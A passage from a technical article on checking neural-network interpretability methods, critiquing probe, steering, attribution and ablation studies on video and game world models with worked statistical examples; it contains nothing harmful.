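For most networks, nobody knows the correct attribution. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, got around this by inventing a climate. They generated a million synthetic maps of sea temperature with 458 grid points each, and gave every point its own function $C_i$, made of straight segments and equal to zero at zero. The quantity to predict was the sum

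$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \dots + C_{458}(x_{458})$$

With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of point $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$. A fully connected network was trained on 900,000 of the maps, and its attributions were compared with these true values. The comparison is fair only if the network approximates $F$ almost perfectly, since otherwise an error may come from the network rather than the attribution method.

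A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), uses a convolutional network and images of circular and square frames. The circles count in favour of one class and the squares against it, so the benchmark can expose methods that get the sign wrong.

Because $F$ is a sum of separate functions, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all return exactly $C_i(x_i)$ when applied to $F$ itself. Gradient × input can still fail. For example, if $C_i$ rises with a slope of 2 until $x_i = 1$ and is flat above that, the true contribution at $x_i = 3$ is 2, but gradient × input gives 0. The design leaves out interactions between inputs, such as $\min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, and a ball that appears in several frames produces that kind of interaction.

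A similar benchmark for dynamics models would need data that determines which input frames matter. A researcher could place the ball in an unrelated random row in each input frame and set its next row to $2r_t - r_{t-1}$, so that only one set of weights fits the data. Ordinary straight-line motion wouldn't work because several formulas fit it equally well.

### Comparing predicted and observed changes

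For a trained model with no known answer, the best check is to treat an attribution as a forecast and test it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, state this as two conditions. Agreement requires the change that the scores predict, $\hat{\Delta}$, to be close to the change that an intervention produces:

$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

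where $\xi$ is a tolerance. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered state. They argue that methods applied after ordinary training cannot guarantee either condition. They work for Guide Labs, which trains its own language model to meet such conditions, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the test itself is useful for any model.

In the tracing example, the ball was in row 20 in the recipient and row 40 in the donor, and patching unit 37 moved the predicted ball by 4 rows. The gradient forecast multiplies the difference between the donor's and recipient's activations by the gradient in the recipient's run, and adds up the results over the map. Suppose it gives these invented results:

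| Units patched | Forecast from gradients | Observed shift |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 37 | 5 rows | 4 rows |
| Unit 12 | 0 rows | 0 rows |
| Unit 50 | 0 rows | 0 rows |
| Units 12 and 50 together | 0 rows | 6 rows |

With a tolerance of one row, the forecast is right for each unit alone but badly wrong for units 12 and 50 together. Later layers move the ball only when both units change, so neither has a gradient. A researcher who patched only high-scoring units would miss them, so the test should also include some randomly chosen low-scoring units, patched alone and in groups.

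Integrated gradients can help here if the path runs from the recipient's activations to the donor's. By completeness, the scores for the layer's 64 units then add up to the 16 rows that patching the whole layer produced, with the joint effect of units 12 and 50 divided between them. If each unit gets 3 rows, the scores correctly predict 6 rows for patching both, but they don't correctly predict the effect of patching either one alone.

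The path may also pass through states that the model never produces on real frames. Halfway along it, unit 37's map contains a half-strength response in row 20 and another in row 40, as if the court held two faint balls. If so, the gradients there may reveal little about how the model normally uses the unit. The researcher can check by running the model from a few points on the path and looking at the predicted frames.

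## Studies that applied several methods to the same dynamics model

Researchers have rarely checked one method against another on the same dynamics model. Three studies from 2026 come close, all using probes. Zhang probed two models of Atari games and edited one of them along the directions the probes found. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues looked for units tuned to the direction of motion and tried to change the direction a probe would read. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis tested whether models that hold readable information about a variable also predict how actions will change it. None of the three studies labels units by IoU, so they provide only indirect evidence about such labels.

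The studies also differ in what they count as success, which limits how far their results can be compared.

| Study | Models | Intervention | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | IRIS, DIAMOND | Shift activations along a probe's direction, or replace image tokens (IRIS only) | Change in IRIS's next-token probabilities |
| Joseph and colleagues | V-JEPA 2, VideoMAE-v2 | Edit activations so that probes read a new direction, or mask attention | Readings from probes on the same encoder |
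| Vakalis | Mainly LeWM and PreJEPA | Take different actions from the same starting state | Match between imagined and real effects |

### Probes on IRIS and DIAMOND

Zhang trained linear and MLP probes on every layer of both models, using frames from Breakout and Pong. The table gives the best layer's $R^2$ for Breakout.

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
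|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| IRIS, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.9987 | 0.9999 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND, MLP probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.9994 | 0.9998 |

The paddle's position and the score can be read almost perfectly from raw pixels, so the models' near-perfect results in those columns are no evidence that they learned to represent either. The random model's −1.14 for the paddle is suspicious, because an untrained network usually preserves enough of the image for a probe to locate a large object. Overfitting may have lowered this baseline, as it probably did for the ball in raw pixels.

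The ball's height is much harder to read than its horizontal position. An $R^2$ of 0.85 corresponds to a typical error of 39% of the position's standard deviation, and 0.58 to an error of 65%. In IRIS, an MLP barely helps with the height, so a nonlinear code probably doesn't explain the difficulty.

Both models did better on Pong. For the ball's position, IRIS scored 0.97 with a linear probe and 0.995 with an MLP, and DIAMOND scored 0.98 and 0.99. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because its scene is simpler. The opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, which could also explain part of the result for the ball's height.

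These results matter for choosing which layer to dissect. In IRIS on Breakout, the encoder already had an $R^2$ of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised it only to 0.85, so nearly all the position information the probe could read was present before the transformer made any prediction. In DIAMOND, linear probes scored as low as −1.45 in the early encoder stages and 0.78 at the deepest one. Information about the ball's position must reach the deepest stage through the early stages or through a shortcut around them. If dissection found a ball unit in an early stage, the negative probe score would therefore be weak evidence against its label.

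### A correlation that almost any direction would produce

Zhang's evidence that the model uses these positions comes from edits to layer 5 of IRIS on Breakout. The edit adds a multiple of the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, scaled to length 1, to the hidden state $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha \hat{w}$$

Zhang measured how much the edit changed the next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and positive otherwise. The correlation between the size of the edit, $|\alpha|$, and the divergence was 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, its height and the paddle's position. Zhang concludes that the model functionally uses the representations.

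The correlation cannot support that conclusion, because almost any direction would produce it. The divergence is zero when $\alpha$ is zero and can never be negative, so its curve is flat at that point. For small edits it therefore rises roughly with the square of the edit:

$$D(\alpha) \approx c\,\alpha^2$$

The constant $c$ depends on the direction, but it has no effect on the correlation. Let $x$ be the size of the edit, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The covariance of $x$ and $x^2$ is $1/4 - 1/2 \times 1/3 = 1/12$. The variance of $x$ is also 1/12, and the variance of $x^2$ is $1/5 - 1/9 = 4/45$. The correlation is therefore

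$$r = \frac{1/12}{\sqrt{1/12 \times 4/45}} = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{4} \approx 0.97$$

On a coarse grid of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation is 0.96. A random direction would give the same correlation as long as it had some effect and the edits were small enough. Zhang reports no random-direction control. The two ball directions also had the same correlation even though their probes differed greatly in quality (0.85 and 0.58), as we would expect if the correlation reflects the shape of the curve.

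The size of the change is more informative. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. If these values are in the usual natural-log units, Pinsker's inequality implies that the ball edit moved at most about 3% of the probability between tokens, and the paddle edit at most about 13%. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but edits of the same length may not move the ball and the paddle by the same number of pixels. Each edit changes its probe's reading by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the probe's unscaled weight vector, and $\lVert w \rVert$ can differ between probes. The comparison would be fairer if each edit aimed for the same shift in pixels.

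*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a language-model study, uses suitable controls. It compares each probe-derived edit with edits along a random direction and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, keeping the layer, strength and size of the edit the same. If random directions in IRIS gave an average divergence of 0.0002, the ball direction, at 0.002, would be ten times as influential as a typical direction. If they gave 0.002, it would be unremarkable. All of these directions could still have a correlation of 0.97.

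Other work also gives some reason to doubt probe directions in general. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), which tests a language model and a small synthetic task, argues that unregularized probes tend to find directions that fail under intervention. Zhang's probes were regularized with a penalty on large weights, but the negative scores suggest that the penalty was too weak for some layers. Yao and colleagues found that probe-derived edits rarely produced lasting gains in rollouts.

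The same mistake is easy to make with a labelled unit. If a researcher ablates unit 37 by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the divergence will probably rise smoothly and correlate strongly with the size of the edit. That would happen for most units that influence the output, whatever their labels.

### Attention and token ablation in IRIS

Zhang also examined where IRIS's 40 attention heads attend. The entropy of their attention ranged from 1.0 to 1.75, which is equivalent to attending evenly to between three and six tokens. The maximum, for attention spread evenly over 17 tokens, is 2.83. The four most selective heads concentrated on different parts of the screen, which Zhang interprets as a division of labour for tracking game elements.

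An attention head can prefer one region of the screen without tracking an object, as can a unit that responds to a fixed place. Researchers could distinguish this preference from tracking by applying the episode shuffle used for dissection to each head's attention and the ball's position.

For token ablation, Zhang replaced each of the 16 image tokens with zero, the mean or a random possible token. On Breakout, the token rankings were nearly the same for all three replacements, with rank correlations of 0.93 between zero and mean and above 0.99 between zero and random. The top left token, which covers part of the score display and the bricks, mattered most. Replacing it caused a divergence above 1.0 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

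The agreement makes it unlikely that the ranking is an artefact of one replacement value, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions depend on the ball. The damage from ablating a token correlated with "ball distance" at about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong. Taken literally, this means that tokens farther from the ball mattered more. Zhang's conclusion that tokens containing objects are disproportionately important may still hold for the score and the bricks, but these correlations don't establish it for the ball.

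The comparison between methods is also narrow. The probes cover two models and two games, but Zhang reports edits along probe directions only for IRIS on Breakout, at one layer. No intervention was used to test the ball's representation in DIAMOND, the easier of the two models to dissect.

### Units tuned to direction in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues come closest to dissection because they measured individual units. They studied two families of video model, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns patches of video into lists of numbers, and a predictor, which forecasts those numbers for hidden or future patches. VideoMAE-v2 learns by reconstructing missing pixels. The main analysis used only the encoders, so it concerns how the networks represent a clip they are given rather than how they predict what comes next.

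Joseph and colleagues generated 392 short videos of a ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds. They also used IntPhys, a set of matched videos in which objects either behave normally or do something impossible, such as vanishing. About a third of the way through the V-JEPA 2 encoders, probes rose from near chance to 85–95% accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos. The ball's direction became readable at the same depth, but its speed was readable from the first layers. The researchers call this depth the "Physics Emergence Zone".

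To find direction-tuned units in V-JEPA 2, they fitted each unit's activation $y$ at each patch and time to the direction of motion $\theta$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_{\cos}\cos\theta + \beta_{\sin}\sin\theta$$

This is a smooth version of the tuning curve described earlier. If $\beta_0 = 2$, $\beta_{\cos} = -1$ and $\beta_{\sin} = 0$, the unit's activation is 3 for leftward motion and 1 for rightward motion. At layer 8 of 24, most MLP units were strongly tuned, and their preferred directions covered the full circle.

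Some of this tuning could come from the ball's position. The ball started within 2 metres of the centre and could travel more than 4 metres during a clip. Late in the clip, a patch near the right edge would contain the ball almost only when it was moving right, so even a plain ball detector there would seem tuned to rightward motion. The researchers have evidence against this explanation for the layer as a whole, because a direction probe trained on one half of the frame worked much better on the other half from about layer 8 onwards than in earlier layers. That evidence does not apply to individual units, which would still need the same-place comparison described for tuning curves.

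Dissection could also miss a real direction unit in this model. After the transition, each patch alone carries enough information to decode the direction, so a unit might respond across the whole frame rather than just where the ball is. Suppose the ball covers 4 of the 196 patches, and a unit is active in all 196 when the ball moves left and in none otherwise. Its IoU for "ball moving left" is 4 / 196, or 0.02, which is below the original cut-off. Counting frames instead of patches would give an IoU of 1. Both scores are therefore worth computing for motion concepts in a transformer.

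### Steering one direction or many

Joseph and colleagues next tried to change the ball's direction as represented in the activations. Editing the circular pattern formed by the tuned units did not work well, so they looked for more dimensions in the layer that encode direction. They trained a linear probe for the ball's direction, removed the part of the activations that the probe used, and trained another probe on the remainder, repeating this until the probes failed. At the transition, the representation of direction took up roughly 40 to 50 dimensions.

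They then changed the activations within this space so that the probes would read a chosen target angle. Steering along a single probe's direction left an average error of over 80°, little better than the average of about 90° expected without steering. Steering along all the probes' directions reduced the error to less than 0.5°.

The figure of less than 0.5° is weak evidence that the steering worked. The method solves for activations that make every steering probe output the target, so measuring the result with those probes would mainly check the arithmetic. A better test used a new probe trained on separate videos, and the edit generalised to it when steering used 20 probes. The new probe's average error from the target fell from 82.9° without steering to 11.9° with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50° with one to five.

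An invented example shows why one direction has so little effect. Suppose the new probe averages 20 equally important copies of the ball's direction, all of which indicate 0°, and the target is 90°. Changing one copy gives a horizontal component of 19/20 and a vertical component of 1/20. The decoded angle is then

$$\arctan\left(\frac{1}{19}\right) \approx 3^\circ$$

which leaves an error of 87°. Changing ten copies gives 45°, and changing all 20 gives 90°. A unit that contributes to only one copy may be sharply tuned and correctly labelled, yet ablating it alone would barely affect the decoded direction. Joseph and colleagues did not ablate individual units, so this remains a prediction for the units they found.

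In all of these tests, success meant that a probe read the target. Nobody ran V-JEPA 2's predictor on the steered activations to see whether it forecast a ball moving in the new direction. The experiment is good evidence that the encoder represents direction with a distributed code, but it does not test whether that code controls a prediction.

A separate experiment masked short-range attention at the transition, then probed the encoder again. The table shows some of the results. Each time step covers two frames.

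| Attention masked | Direction $R^2$ | Accuracy at spotting impossible videos | Accuracy at classifying photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Patches up to 3 away | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Patches up to 1 time step away | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

The ball's direction could be read almost perfectly with either mask alone, but hardly at all with both. Testing only one mask at a time would have wrongly suggested that local attention matters little for direction. Group ablation guards against the same mistake when testing units. Accuracy on photographs stayed stable, which is evidence that the masks did not damage the model generally, though masking an equal amount of long-range attention would be a closer control.

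### A single concept vector in VideoMAE

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. Alam trained probes on VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer encoder, to distinguish possible from impossible IntPhys videos. The best probe, at layer 5, was right 70.1% of the time. Alam then scaled the probe's weight vector to length 1, multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ and added it to every patch's activations. The predicted probability that a video was impossible rose to 1.0 at $\alpha = 5$ and fell to about 0 at $\alpha = -5$.

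The edit used the direction of the same probe that scored the result. At layer 5, adding $\alpha \hat{w}$ to every patch changes the average by $\alpha \hat{w}$, which raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. A large enough edit therefore pushes every video to the chosen side, whether or not the network uses the information.

The evidence for localisation has a similar problem. Edits at layers 0 to 5 changed the probe's decisions, while edits at layers 6 to 11 changed none. Alam concludes that the effect is localised to the Physics Emergence Zone and earlier layers. But the probe reads layer 5, and later layers cannot affect an earlier one in a single pass, so edits after layer 5 would have no effect on the probe in any such network.

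Alam also found that two or three directions held most of the readable information, whereas Joseph and colleagues needed about 20 for the same kind of judgement in V-JEPA 2. Alam's probe started only 20 percentage points above chance, so removing a few directions was enough to bring it down to chance. The models also differ, and Joseph and colleagues found no reliable transition in the smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2. The two studies therefore do not show that plausibility is easier to control than direction. Scoring Alam's edit with a new probe at layer 8 or 9 would be a fairer comparison, because later layers could have preserved or discarded the change by then.

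### Vakalis's three gates

Vakalis studied models that do make predictions and compared those predictions with the outcomes of real actions in a simulator. The main experiment used three checkpoints of LeWM trained on Cheetah, a simulated running animal. The variable of interest was its torso speed.

The test has three stages, which Vakalis calls gates. All of them use the same kind of ridge probe, fitted on separate simulator runs before the evaluation began.

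1. Capture. The probe must be able to read the current speed from the model's encoding of a real observation.
2. Real effects. The researcher takes different actions from the same starting state in the simulator for five steps, encodes the real outcomes and reads the speeds. The probe must be able to detect how much the actions changed the speed.
3. Propagation. The model imagines the same five steps from the same starting state. The probe reads the speed from the imagined result, and the researcher compares the imagined effect of the actions with the real one.

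The third result can be interpreted only if the first two succeed. Otherwise, a poor score could mean that the model never encoded the speed or that the probe was too crude to detect the effect. The comparisons at the third stage include a prediction that the action has no effect and the probe's error when applied to the real outcome.

Vakalis also ran the test on a second task, Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object on a hinge. He also ran it on PreJEPA, a family of models that predict the features of a fixed image encoder. The table gives $R^2$ at each stage. "Severe" means the score for imagined effects and the top of its 95% interval were both below zero.

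| Task and model | Current speed | Real effects | Imagined effects | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWM | 0.579 to 0.609 | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 | 3 of 3 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA | Passed | About 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 | 0 of 5 |
| Finger Spin, LeWM | 0.539 to 0.555 | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 | 1 of 3 |

The Cheetah result for LeWM is a clear case of a model containing readable information that its predictions fail to update correctly. An $R^2$ of −6.33 means that the squared error was 7.3 times that of the baseline, so predicting that the actions made no difference would have been more accurate.

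The second gate is a weak point here. The probe explained only 13% to 20% of the variance in real effects, so even a model that imagined the outcome perfectly would have had a low score. The probe's low accuracy alone cannot explain scores far below zero, because the same probe did much better on the real outcomes. But the probe was trained on encodings of real frames, so if LeWM represents speed along a slightly different direction in its imagined states, the probe will misread them even when they contain the information. Training a second probe on imagined states, with the real outcomes as labels, would help distinguish a wrong prediction from a correct one that is encoded differently.

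### Right overall, wrong in the direction that matters

LeWM responded to the actions, and the imagined change in its features pointed in nearly the same direction as the real change, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). But the part of the change that the speed probe reads was almost unrelated to the real effect on speed, and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Vakalis describes this as a rotation with excess gain.

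A change can look right overall and still be wrong for one variable, because that variable may account for only a small part of it. Suppose that an action really changes two features by (6, 1), where the second is speed, and that the model predicts (6, −2). The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{6 \times 6 + 1 \times (-2)}{\sqrt{37}\sqrt{40}} = 0.88$$

although the predicted effect on speed has the wrong sign and twice the right size.

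The rotation and gain are enough to explain the negative scores. List the real effects of all the tested actions as $e$ and the imagined effects as $\hat{e}$. Let $g$ be the ratio of their lengths and $c$ the cosine similarity between them. With "no effect" as the baseline,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{e} - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = 2gc - g^2$$

If $c$ is zero, gains $g$ of 1.7 and 2.6 give $R^2$ values of −2.9 and −6.8, close to the reported range. The formula also fits PreJEPA, which shrinks the effects towards zero. When $g$ is small, $R^2$ is close to zero whatever the direction.

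None of the five PreJEPA models had the severe failure, and only one of the three LeWM runs on Finger Spin did. All 11 models in the table predicted the outcome less accurately than the probe could read it, but this weaker finding is modest because the probe was given the encoding of the real outcome.

Vakalis also tested the models on a shared set of starting states. LeWM failed the second gate under the actions of a trained policy, so Vakalis could not judge its imagined effects. In another test, three models of TD-MPC2, which learns its dynamics together with predictions of reward, failed one of the first two gates in all 24 combinations of checkpoint, starting states and action size. These failures show how often a probe that works on one set of data is too weak for another. They are not evidence that the models predict well or badly, because the gates come before any test of a prediction.

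### Why a coarser measure favoured LeWM

The same paper also used a simpler measure, which compares several task variables read from a model's imagined outcome with their real values. On Cheetah, LeWM's error was 0.384, against 0.840 for a TD-MPC2 model trained on the same task. LeWM's error was still lower when Vakalis used MLP probes and when the comparison covered only variables that could be read well from both models.

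The two measures can disagree because most of an outcome may depend on the starting state rather than on the action. Suppose that the cheetah's speed varies between starting states with a variance of 1, and that different actions add a variance of only 0.01. A model carries the starting speed forward perfectly but imagines action effects that are unrelated to the real ones and 2.5 times too large. The variance of its error is

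$$0.01 \times (1 + 2.5^2) = 0.0725$$

The $R^2$ is $1 - 0.0725 / 1.01 = 0.93$ for the final speed and $1 - 0.0725 / 0.01 = -6.25$ for the effects of actions. Both scores are correct. The second is lower because subtracting the outcomes of two actions from the same starting state removes the part that the model predicts well.

The simpler measure was still informative about planning. Across five released sizes of TD-MPC2, models with larger errors on task variables earned lower returns on Cheetah (rank correlation −0.90), while their reward-prediction errors were all small (0.03 to 0.09). The largest model had the worst error on task variables, and its return collapsed even though its reward predictions were among the best. However, the five models are related and were all tested on one task, and with so few models, a correlation of −0.90 differs from a perfect ordering by only one swap of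 adjacent ranks.

### From layer probes to unit labels

Vakalis's results on DreamerV3 show that the choice of activations can decide what a probe finds. DreamerV3 samples its representation $z_t$ from a set of probabilities. At all four checkpoints, probes could read the current task variables from the scores used to compute those probabilities, but not from the sample $z_t$ or the recurrent state $h_t$. Yao and colleagues found that edits persisted mainly through $h_t$, though on other tasks. A failed probe on $h_t$ would therefore be poor evidence that $h_t$ has no role in later predictions, and the same applies to a unit in $h_t$ that dissection leaves unlabeled.

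A researcher could adapt the three gates to a labelled unit in a model that predicts images. The paddle is a better choice than the ball because actions move it directly. Suppose dissection has labelled a unit "paddle". The researcher runs the game twice from the same state, moving the paddle up in one run and down in the other. After five frames, the two paddle positions are 10 rows apart.

The unit should first mark the paddle in the starting frame. When the model processes the real frames from the end of each run, the unit's active regions should also be about 10 rows apart. If both conditions hold, the researcher lets the model predict the same five steps by itself and measures the distance again. A distance of 9 rows would support the label during prediction too.

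If the distance is only 2 rows, the researcher should look at the predicted images before rejecting the label. If the paddles in those images are also 2 rows apart, the unit still tracks the paddle, and the model mispredicts the action's effect. If they are 10 rows apart, the model places the paddle correctly without relying on this unit, and the label holds only for real frames.

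## Scoring agreement and explaining disagreement

Dissection, probing, ablation and attribution can each score every unit in a layer. The simplest way to compare two of these methods is to check whether they rank the units similarly.

### Comparing two rankings

Suppose unit 37 is in a layer of 64 units (all the numbers for this layer are invented). For each unit, the researcher has an IoU for "ball" and an ablation effect, which is the share of ball pixels lost when that unit alone is ablated. The two scores have a correlation of 0.35 across the layer.

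Noise may explain part of the gap between 0.35 and 1. Ablating one unit often changes very little, so a different set of episodes could produce a different ranking. To measure the noise, the researcher splits the test episodes into two halves, scores every unit on each half and correlates the two sets of scores. If the halves correlate at $r$, the reliability of the score on the full set is about $2r/(1+r)$. For example, correlations of 0.82 for IoU and 0.33 for the ablation effect give reliabilities of about 0.9 and 0.5.

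Noise shrinks the correlation between two scores by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing by that number gives an estimate of the correlation without noise:

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5}} = \frac{0.35}{0.67} = 0.52$$

Even if both methods measured the same property, the researcher could expect a correlation of only 0.67. The observed value is about half of that. The corrected value is still well below 1, so the methods probably rank the units differently, and more episodes would not make the rankings agree.

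The estimate is rough. With 64 units, the 95% interval for the raw correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.55, so the corrected value could lie between 0.17 and 0.82, even before allowing for uncertainty in the reliabilities. The correction also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If both scores come from the same episodes, a few odd episodes can push both in the same direction, and the correction then exaggerates the agreement. It is safer to compute the IoU on one half of the episodes and the ablation effect on the other, and to use the half-set reliabilities, 0.82 and 0.33, in the formula.

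Researchers usually care most about the units at the top. Suppose the eight units with the highest IoU and the eight with the largest ablation effect have three in common. Two random lists of eight would share $8 \times 8 / 64 = 1$ unit on average. The probability that they share exactly $m$ is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{8}{m}\binom{56}{8-m}}{\binom{64}{8}}$$

Summing these probabilities gives a 5.4% chance of three or more shared units and a 0.6% chance of four or more. Three shared units are therefore weak evidence of agreement, and weaker still if the researcher compared four methods. Four methods make six pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares three or more units is about 29%. The researcher should also fix the length of the lists in advance, because agreement will usually look better at some lengths than at others.

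### Agreement for a shared wrong reason

Two methods can agree without either being right about the ball. Some units vary a lot from frame to frame, and others hardly change. A unit that hardly changes will tend to have a low IoU, because its strongest activations are mostly noise. It will also tend to have a small ablation effect, because replacing its activation with the mean alters almost nothing. Suppose each score has a correlation of 0.6 with the unit's variability. That alone would produce a correlation of 0.36 between the two scores. The partial correlation removes this contribution:

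$$\frac{0.35 - 0.6 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}\,\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2}} = \frac{-0.01}{0.64} = -0.02$$

In this case, all of the apparent agreement came from variability. Comparing only units that vary by similar amounts would show the same thing.

Shared labels and frames cause a similar problem. If the masks lag one frame behind the images, dissection and probing will both give higher scores to units that mark the ball's previous position. If the opponent's paddle follows the ball in every episode, both will give higher scores to paddle units. The second method then adds little evidence. Suppose 2 of the 64 units are real ball units, and each method passes 90% of them and 10% of the rest. One method alone passes 1.8 real units and 6.2 others on average, so 23% of the units it passes are real. If two methods make independent errors, 1.62 real units and 0.62 others pass both on average, so 72%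 of the units that pass both are real. If the second method repeats the first one's errors, the figure stays at 23%.

Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification*, describe shared errors of this kind in dynamics models. Researchers often test whether a model responds to actions by replacing the actions with zeros, shuffling them or borrowing them from another episode, then checking whether the predictions get worse. Xu, Chen and Li simulated a world in which the actions had no effect but each depended on earlier events hidden from the model. The actions therefore carried information about those events, and predictions got worse without them. The replacement checks indicated an effect in 64% to 100% of test episodes. Running all three checks would not have exposed the error, and neither would using a better model, because it would learn to use that information more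 thoroughly.

The solution is to change whatever the methods have in common. For unit 37, that means using episodes where the paddle and ball move independently, and a sample of frames where a person has checked the ball's position by eye.

### Voting among methods

Some researchers use agreement between methods as a substitute for a known answer. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language models, said that the field had no standard benchmarks, so even studies of the same model could not be compared. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) responded in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* by counting each method's choice of a neuron as a vote. They hypothesized that neurons picked by several methods carry more information about a concept than neurons picked by only one.

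They compared six methods on three language models with 768 neurons per layer, using grammatical concepts such as parts of speech. IoU was computed over words instead of pixels. Probeless takes a neuron's average activation on words that fit the concept and subtracts its average on other words. Lasso, Ridge and LCA train a linear probe and rank neurons by its weights, differing only in how they penalize large weights. The sixth method fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations and adds neurons one at a time.

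Each method produced lists of its top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. A method's AvgOverlap is the average IoU between its list and the lists of the other five methods. A second score, NeuronVote, measures each method's overlap with a consensus list, which combines the rankings and gives more points to neurons near the top. The table gives the results for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
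|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random list | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The random list scores about what would be expected by chance for lists of these lengths. IoU scores much higher, but an overlap of 0.156 between two lists of 30 neurons still means they share only about eight.

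Voting can favor a group of methods that agree with each other, which Fan and colleagues call a lobby. Suppose three of six methods always produce the same list, and the other three produce lists that overlap with no other list. Each member of the lobby gets an AvgOverlap of 2/5, or 0.4, and the others get 0, whichever list is correct. Three of the six methods in the study were closely related, and two of them, LCA and Lasso, shared up to 64% of their neurons. There is some evidence that similarity between methods did not fully explain which lists overlapped. Probeless trains no probe, yet it shared up to 66% of its neurons with LCA. IoU and Probeless both work directly from activations, yet they shared at most 30%.

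The more common alternative is to train a classifier on the selected neurons and measure how well it predicts the concept. This favours methods based on probes, and it barely separates good lists of neurons from bad ones. With 100 neurons, the classifier reached 98% accuracy on the Ridge list, 95% on the IoU list and 92% on a random list.

None of the six methods intervenes on the network, so even a unanimous vote would not show that the model uses a neuron. For a dynamics model, it makes sense to count kinds of evidence instead of methods. IoU and correlation with the mask are one kind, ridge and MLP probes are another, and ablation and patching are a third. Adding up the votes would also hide the most interesting cases. If a unit has a high IoU with the ball mask but no ablation effect, a middling total would not mean that it partly detects the ball, and the reason for the mismatch matters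 more than the total.

### Calibration on networks with a known mechanism

A better check on a method is to run it on a network whose mechanism the researcher already knows. Tracr, a tool released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows which component computes which step. But these networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on them may fail on a network that learned from data.

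Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used training to get a known mechanism into more ordinary networks. They assigned each step of a program to a component of a transformer, then trained the transformer on three goals:

1. It should give the right answer on normal inputs.
2. When the researcher patches an assigned component from a donor input, the output should change just as the program's would if its matching step took the donor's value.
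3. When the researcher patches any other component, the output should stay the same.

The third goal was new, and it was necessary because without it, components outside the intended mechanism still affected the output. The finished collection has 86 networks.

On 16 of these networks, Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding the connections a network uses. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the method ranks a connection inside the mechanism above one outside it. ACDC, which intervenes on connections, beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask over the network ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, based mainly on mechanisms worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two. Plain gradient attribution did poorly, but a version with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC.

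These rankings may not carry over to other networks. The gradients in the benchmark's networks were very small, possibly because of the special training, which would put plain gradients at a disadvantage. Methods based on patching may have an advantage because patching is part of the training objective. The answer key is also open to some doubt, because some components outside the intended mechanism had an effect under zero ablation, though none did under mean ablation. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the built-in mechanisms may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Their third training goal allows a component to make a constant contribution to the output, which zero ablation would remove.

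InterpBench covers small transformers with one task each, and its known mechanisms are in attention heads and MLP layers, not single units. To calibrate unit labels, a researcher could train small dynamics models of Pong in the same way, with three kinds of planted mechanism. In the first, one unit alone sets the ball's position. In the second, ten units set it jointly, so that patching any one has almost no effect but patching all ten moves the ball. In the third, a unit tracks the ball, but the training objective penalises any influence it has on the output. Running every method on all three would measure how often each one errs and how often two of them err on the same unit. The second rate is more useful because it determines whether the share of real units in the earlier calculation is closer to 72% or to 23%.

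### Null and power checks on published dynamics models

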